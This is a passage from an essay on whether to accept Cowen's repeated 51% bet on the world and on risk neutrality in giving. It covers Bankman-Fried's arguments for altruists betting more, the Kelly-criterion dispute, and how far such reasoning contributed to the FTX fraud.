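Constantin proposes a different fix, treating any sufficiently improbable event as impossible and maximising expected value over the rest. She argues that real measurements have limited precision, so below some probability we cannot distinguish a tiny chance from none. She also thinks people confuse two kinds of risk-taking. Founding a company with a 20% chance of success is ordinary and needs no unusual theory to justify it, unlike accepting *any* chance of success, however small, as long as the prize is big enough.

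Suppose a player ignores every chance below one in a million. If each round carries a 90% chance of survival, the chance of surviving them all falls below that threshold after 131 rounds, so the player treats Cowen's 200 rounds as certain destruction and refuses. The player also refuses to play forever, for the same reason.

But the rule about small probabilities is no reason to refuse a single round, because 51% is not small. MacAskill made this point to Cowen. He thinks expected value theory does go wrong when the chances are tiny and the values are enormous, but that could not explain his reluctance to take this bet.

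The rule of ignoring tiny chances also gives little protection in a long game at 51%. With a one-in-a-million cut-off, the best plan is to play exactly 20 rounds, which leaves a 1-in-700,000 chance that anything survives. Even that limit applies only if the player considers the whole plan from the start. Someone who looks only at the next round sees a 51% chance of winning every time, which is never small enough to ignore, so they keep playing.

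The cut-off is also arbitrary, and it makes the player timid in the sense of the trilemma. A large enough prize justifies almost any sacrifice if its probability is just above the cut-off, but no prize justifies any sacrifice if its probability is just below. The answer can depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. In a fair lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below a cut-off of one in a million, but one of them will win.

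### Where the theory stops

Cowen saw utilitarianism as "only a mid-scale theory", with limits at both ends. At the small end, he thought it could not tell a person how to live. He also thought it no accident that Pascal's wager (in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else), the repugnant conclusion and the 51% bet all appear when philosophers push the theory to extremes. He therefore did not look for a better formula or think each problem needed its own fix.

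Cowen argued that people reason morally from a partial point of view that they cannot completely leave. He asked MacAskill to imagine a war between humans and intelligent aliens. MacAskill thought it a toss-up whether a human or an alien civilisation would have the better future, but Cowen said he would bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans. In a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Cowen said that people and governments are far too partial in practice, and that effective altruists are right to push them towards impartiality. But he denied that impartiality could settle every comparison, however large.

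Partiality answers the independence argument for the bet, which assumes that one surviving world is equally good whichever world it is. Someone who cares especially about the people on this Earth would not accept a planet of strangers as a fair replacement, and so has a reason to keep the Earth they have.

MacAskill called any such limit ad hoc in reply to Cowen, who had just said the same of MacAskill's appeal to diminishing returns. Both have a point, since MacAskill also sets a limit somewhere. He admitted that he does not act on a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinitely good heaven, although the arithmetic implies that he should. But he thought Cowen's position had more drawbacks than it seemed to. Any moral view, utilitarian or not, needs an account of when it is good to bring new people into existence, and every such account has implausible implications. He suspected that Cowen would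 have to give up on moral consistency altogether.

*Puzzles for Some*, a reply to Chappell, sides with Cowen. It argues that these puzzles trouble only people who are attracted to very formal theories, and that others can reject the assumptions behind them. That is a fair defence of refusing Cowen's bet, which most people can do without a theory, but it works less well for real decisions at the same scale. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war has to weigh a small chance of losing nearly everything against definite costs now, and being told that the question is too big does little to help it.

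Another reason to refuse is that the lives at stake belong to other people, so even a good gamble might not be the player's to take. Pettigrew describes eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader has to choose between a safe descent and a dangerous climb, and cannot consult the others. She knows five would want to go on and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone choosing for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members.

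Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation is a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. They claim only that the duty fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that it exists.

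If the duty exists, it clearly forbids Cowen's bet, because the player exposes eight billion people to a 49% chance of death without asking them. Contractualism offers a way to support the duty. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* describes contractualism as the view that morality is about what we can justify to the people our actions affect. Winning the bet would give the new Earth's inhabitants their lives, but declining it does not wrong them, because they never exist. The people on this Earth, however, could reasonably complain about the risk even if they survived it.

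This objection is hard to apply because almost every public decision puts somebody at risk without their agreement. Pettigrew thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens would refuse the risk. The objection therefore depends on which risks count as significant. A 10% chance of killing everyone surely does, so this objection, unlike most of the others, is as strong against Cowen's second offer as against his first. But it does not apply to the demon with the dice, who puts no existing person in danger, so someone who thinks it would be mad to keep rolling needs a different reason to stop.

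## Risk neutrality with money, and the collapse of FTX

The bet on the world was hypothetical, but Bankman-Fried had billions of real dollars, and he argued publicly that people who plan to give their money away should take far bigger financial risks than people who plan to keep it. Someone can be risk-neutral about welfare and still reject this advice, because extra money may do less good. Suppose a donor's first billion dollars does one unit of good and the second does only half a unit. Going double or nothing with the first billion, at a 51% chance of winning, would do 0.51 × 1.5 ≈ 0.77 units of good on average, while keeping the money would do 1.

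### Why he thought altruists should bet more

He set out his argument in a Twitter thread in December 2020, using the example of someone with $100,000 who is offered a single bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run, recommends staking about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, according to the extracts that Constantin reproduces. He thought the Kelly rule suited people for whom going from $10,000 to $100,000 matters about as much as going from $100,000 to $1 million. His own valuation of money was "closer to linear", because he wanted to spend it on problems like malaria, global warming and nuclear war, which would cost trillions of dollars to fix. He would still keep half back, since a bettor who loses everything can't bet again.

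He made the same case to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in an interview recorded in February 2022 and released in April (80,000 Hours, 2022). Bankman-Fried said that doing good never has diminishing returns, because "more good is more good", but that money might. He guessed that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses for it, and concluded that altruists should be "really trying to hit home runs". Wiblin suggested that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion would be madness for someone spending it on themselves, but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

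His main example was the decision to start FTX. He had given it a 20% chance of success, and nobody else at the company was more optimistic. But the largest exchanges were earning a few billion dollars a year, so even a 20% chance of joining them was worth a lot. Constantin considers this a poor example of risk neutrality, because almost any entrepreneur would take that chance.

His own estimate of $100 billion would also limit how long he should keep betting. Suppose a donor has $20 billion, every dollar up to $100 billion does equal good, and any further dollar does none. With a 51% chance of winning each bet, the donor should bet the $20 billion and, if they win, the $40 billion. But at $80 billion they should stop, because a 51% chance of $100 billion to spend usefully is worth only $51 billion. Bankman-Fried gave his figure as a minimum, so he might have bet for a few more rounds.

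### How large one donor is

A hard ceiling is unrealistic, and Bankman-Fried's thread has a better formula, log(*W* + background funds), where *W* is the donor's wealth and the background funds are what everyone else will spend on the same problems. If the background funds are enormous, one donor barely changes the total, and the formula is nearly linear in *W*. If there are none, it becomes log *W*, which is what the Kelly criterion maximises.

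As an illustration, suppose somebody offers a donor with $10 billion a double-or-nothing bet on all of it.

| What others will spend on the same causes | Lowest chance of winning worth accepting |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 50.2% |
| $240 billion | 51.0% |
| $100 billion | 52.3% |
| $20 billion | 58.5% |
| $1 billion | 78.8% |

If the donor's money is a tiny share of a trillion dollars going to the same causes, Bankman-Fried was nearly right. But if only $20 billion will go to those causes, the donor should refuse a bet with a 51% chance of winning, and even one with a 58% chance. So the disagreement is mostly about which row describes the donor's situation.

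Bankman-Fried compared his wealth with the cost of solving the world's problems, but many of the causes he funded were small. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made this criticism in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*. He thought Bankman-Fried's reasoning might work for global health, but that grant-making, political advocacy and movement-building clearly have diminishing returns. Constantin makes a similar point, quoting a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander in which the first dollar pays for superstar lobbyists and the ten-billionth for a hobo with a misspelt "lobbyist" scrawled on his shirt. She argues that organisations can't absorb a billion dollars by doing more of the same.

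Yglesias also criticised 80,000 Hours. In the description of the podcast episode, Wiblin had written that someone choosing between $1 billion to donate and a 10% chance of $15 billion should "swing for the fences", and had called this "totally rational". Wiblin withdrew this in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (2022). He said he had always believed in diminishing returns but had explained himself badly, and that risk neutrality about dollars would be "severely misguided". He leaned towards the certain $1 billion, but would take the gamble if the amounts were a thousand times smaller, because an extra $15 million would raise spending in the fields he cared about by less than 1%.

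The case with billions is closer than his change of mind suggests. By the logarithmic formula, the gamble is better than the certain billion only if other donors will spend more than about $11.5 billion. Wiblin estimated that $15 billion would multiply the resources of these fields by between two and five, which implies that the other donors had between about $4 billion and $15 billion, so either choice could be right. A commenter called Misha argued for the gamble on the grounds that a much richer movement would find large new uses for its money, and Wiblin agreed that both sides had a plausible case.

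The case for risk neutrality is much stronger for small donors. Yglesias imagines 100 altruists who can each choose between $1 million to give away and a 10% chance of $15 million. If they all gamble, they will raise $150 million on average instead of $100 million, and it doesn't matter which of them wins. The logarithmic formula also supports this. For a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, the formula gives a maximum stake of 2% of all the money available to the cause, including other donors' money. If a donor has $10 billion and others have $20 billion, the limit is $600 million. Someone with $50,000 to donate is far below the limit and can stake all of it.

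That works only if the donors' bets are independent. If every small donor bets on the same coin flip, together they stake the whole cause. Wiblin thinks this is a realistic danger, because most large gambles by philanthropists are investments in businesses, and businesses tend to do badly at the same time. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expected the movement to gain billions of dollars from the AI company Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Donors whose wealth is all in one company's shares can't count on each other to make up a loss.

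A large donor's losses do further harm because people plan their work around the money they expect. Yglesias imagines a "Probability Fairy" who offers Bankman-Fried double or nothing on his whole fortune, with a 50.00001% chance of winning. If he loses, everything he funds has to shut down without warning, and Yglesias thinks this harm would far outweigh the benefit of doubling the money. The formula leaves this harm out, so the odds in the table probably favor gambling too much.

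### The quarrel over the Kelly criterion

Under the Kelly criterion, the fraction of your wealth to stake on an even-money bet is your chance of winning minus your chance of losing. With a 51% chance of winning, that is 2%. The table shows what happens over 100 rounds to someone who starts with $1 and always stakes the same fraction of what they have.

| Stake in each round | Wealth after 51 wins and 49 losses | Average wealth over all possible results |
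|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $1.02 | $1.04 |
| 10% (five times Kelly) | $0.74 | $1.22 |
| Everything | $0 | $7.24 |

The bettor who stakes 10% loses money even with typical luck, because each loss leaves less money to stake on later bets. But the average result rises with the size of the stake, because a few very lucky runs pay so much.

Constantin thinks Bankman-Fried made a mathematical mistake. He presented the Kelly criterion as a matter of taste, suited to people who value money logarithmically, but she points out that one can derive it without assuming anything about taste. If a person can make the same kind of bet repeatedly, betting by the Kelly rule will almost certainly leave them richer in the long run than betting any other fixed fraction of their money. It also gives the best median result.

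Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, had already argued against this kind of defence. Someone who cares only about average wealth should stake everything in every round, however many rounds there are. Demski thinks this behaviour looks crazy, but blames it on caring only about average wealth. The median is not a good general guide either, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Demski thinks people find the Kelly rule sensible because their preferences are roughly logarithmic, which makes it a decent rule of thumb.

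Constantin knows that staking everything gives the highest average, but she wrongly says this is only because of scenarios with zero probability. A commenter on her essay points out that an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an average. As in Cowen's bet, the chance of winning every round is tiny but positive as long as the number of rounds is finite, and the prize is large enough to more than offset the low chance of winning it.

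So Demski is right about the mathematics, and Bankman-Fried could reject the Kelly criterion without a mathematical error if he really valued money linearly. His mistake was more likely to assume that he should. His own thread suggests that he did not quite believe this, because he was more cautious in it than in his answer to Cowen. A strictly risk-neutral bettor would have staked the full $100,000 on the single bet in the thread. For such a bettor, future bets are a good reason to hold money back only if the later opportunities are better or don't simply scale with wealth.

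### Whether the reasoning led to the fraud

FTX assured its customers that their deposits were safe. But Bankman-Fried transferred billions of dollars from their accounts to pay for Alameda's investments (Beck, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*). When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them all.

Matthews (2022) argued in the Vox article *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* that "profound philosophical errors" enabled the collapse. He blamed a culture that he called "deeply immature and myopic", rather than longtermism itself or the practice of earning money in order to donate it. Chappell quotes that description in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*. He accepts some of the criticism but thinks Matthews draws the wrong lesson from it. A movement can also enable a fraud by trusting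 and praising the person who commits it, even if its ideas did not motivate him.

The law professor Eric Posner made a more direct accusation during the trial, in Project Syndicate's *The Strange Case of Samuel Bankman-Fried*. He drew on Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, which describes Bankman-Fried calculating expected values even to decide whether to turn up to a meeting. Posner suggests that he weighed the fraud the same way, and that the possibility of prison "shrank to nothing" beside the benefits of saving humanity. This fits Bankman-Fried's habits, but Posner gives no direct evidence that he made such a calculation. Bankman-Fried said that he did not know Alameda owed FTX $8 billion.

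In *Stealing the Future* (2025), the financial journalist David Morris blames a belief that the ends justify the means, which he says Bankman-Fried learned from effective altruism. Beck, who reviewed the book, was not convinced that this was the main influence. Beck considers Morris's best evidence to be Bankman-Fried's sentencing speech, in which he again insisted that FTX would have survived if a balance sheet had not leaked. But claiming that the money was there is different from arguing that it was right to take it. Beck thinks that a gambler's personality may explain at least as much, and that effective altruism may have been "a convenient facade". Torres, a harsh critic of the movement, says that it "produced" Bankman-Fried.

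The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to found effective altruism, discussed Bankman-Fried's motives with Wiblin in June 2023. He pointed out that Bankman-Fried grew up with utilitarianism and was committed to it before he heard of effective altruism. Ord did not think this cleared the movement, which had encouraged Bankman-Fried and given him a good reputation. He also found pride and shame plausible as motives. Bankman-Fried was famous for being rich and generous, and may have tried "one last double or nothing" to avoid losing that. Wiblin added that other financial firms have had similar scandals without any unusual moral philosophy.

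Ord also thought the bets were bad even by Bankman-Fried's own standard. Effective altruism already had a lot of money, so each extra dollar would have done less good, while a failure could damage the whole movement. If Ord is right, Bankman-Fried was not following risk neutrality about welfare correctly. The idea may still have influenced him, since people can act on a principle and calculate badly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bankman-Fried estimated a less than 10% chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion. FTX was bankrupt nine months later. Unlikely events can happen even when a forecast is careful, but many of his bets depended on estimates like this one.

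Yglesias said he did not know what part an appetite for risk had played in the collapse. He thought that Bankman-Fried's stated plan was reckless and showed "poor judgment", but that betraying his customers was much worse. Judge Kaplan made a similar distinction at the sentencing, in a remark that Cowen reproduced: "The funds were not his to use."

Risk neutrality alone doesn't justify stealing, since a risk-neutral investor may still refuse to touch anyone else's savings. To justify taking customers' deposits, Bankman-Fried would also have needed to believe that the money would do more good in his hands than in theirs, and that their right to it did not matter enough to stop him. Benthamite utilitarianism is compatible with both beliefs, although most utilitarians argue that breaking rules against stealing does more harm than good in practice.

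The bet also looks worse once customers' losses are counted. Suppose a donor with $10 billion takes a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, and losing would also cost customers $8 billion. If a dollar is equally valuable to the customers and to charity, the bet is worth 0.51 × 20 − 0.49 × 8 ≈ $6.3 billion, well below the $10 billion the donor already has. The chance of winning would have to be at least about 64% for the bet to be worthwhile. Wiblin made the general point in his clarification that a real donor, unlike a hypothetical one, can do much worse than end up with nothing.

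Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk may have mattered more at an earlier stage. Ellison had testified about his appetite for risky borrowing, and Constantin notes that FTX borrowed against its own token, a strategy that could fail if the token's price fell. Such borrowing makes a sudden shortage of cash more likely, and the shortage creates a temptation to use other people's money. On this account, his views on risk help explain why Alameda was so exposed, but they explain less well why he covered its losses with customers' deposits and lied about it, which also took dishonesty.

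### What effective altruists changed

On 17 November 2022, six days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours added a notice to the interview. The organisation had presented Bankman-Fried as a good example of an ambitious career, and it wrote in the notice, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Wiblin later said he should have asked about the harm that risk-taking can do. His organisation had published advice in 2018 on how people trying to do good can make things worse, but he had thought of this as separate from ambition.

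Constantin reports that Vipul Naik, a writer on effective altruism, thought the whole movement was pushing young people too hard to take risks. Constantin disagrees and wants people to keep taking ordinary risks. Her advice makes sense for a person who can recover from failure, but not for a company that holds other people's savings.

Ord criticised trying to do the most good possible no matter what is sacrificed. Before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had also warned about the dangers of maximisation. Ord gives the example of a choice between saving one life, 99 lives or 100. Someone who insists on the best option treats 99 as a failure, although it is nearly as good as 100 and vastly better than one. In real life, the last small improvement often requires giving up something else that matters. A runner who cares only about their times will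 at first get fitter and happier, but may end up sacrificing their career and relationships to run a few seconds faster.

This matters especially for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Ord thinks there is much to admire in utilitarianism, but he would not kill a million people to save a million and one. If utilitarianism is correct, refusing means one more death, but if it is wrong, killing the million is an atrocity. He also suggests thinking of character as a number, roughly between −1 and 1, that multiplies the rest of a person's impact, so a donor whose number is negative does more harm as their fortune grows.
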